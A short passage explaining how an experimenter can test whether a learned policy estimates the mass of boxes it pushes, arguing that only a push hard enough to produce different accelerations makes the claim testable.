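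The experimenter can weigh the boxes, which the policy cannot do. If two boxes differ in mass but start sliding at the same force, a slow push gives the policy no useful evidence about which one it is pushing, so treating them alike doesn't count against the claim that it can estimate mass. A harder push makes the claim testable because it accelerates the lighter box more. If the policy still makes the same next move with both boxes, in a task where their different masses call for different moves, it has not used the difference in acceleration.
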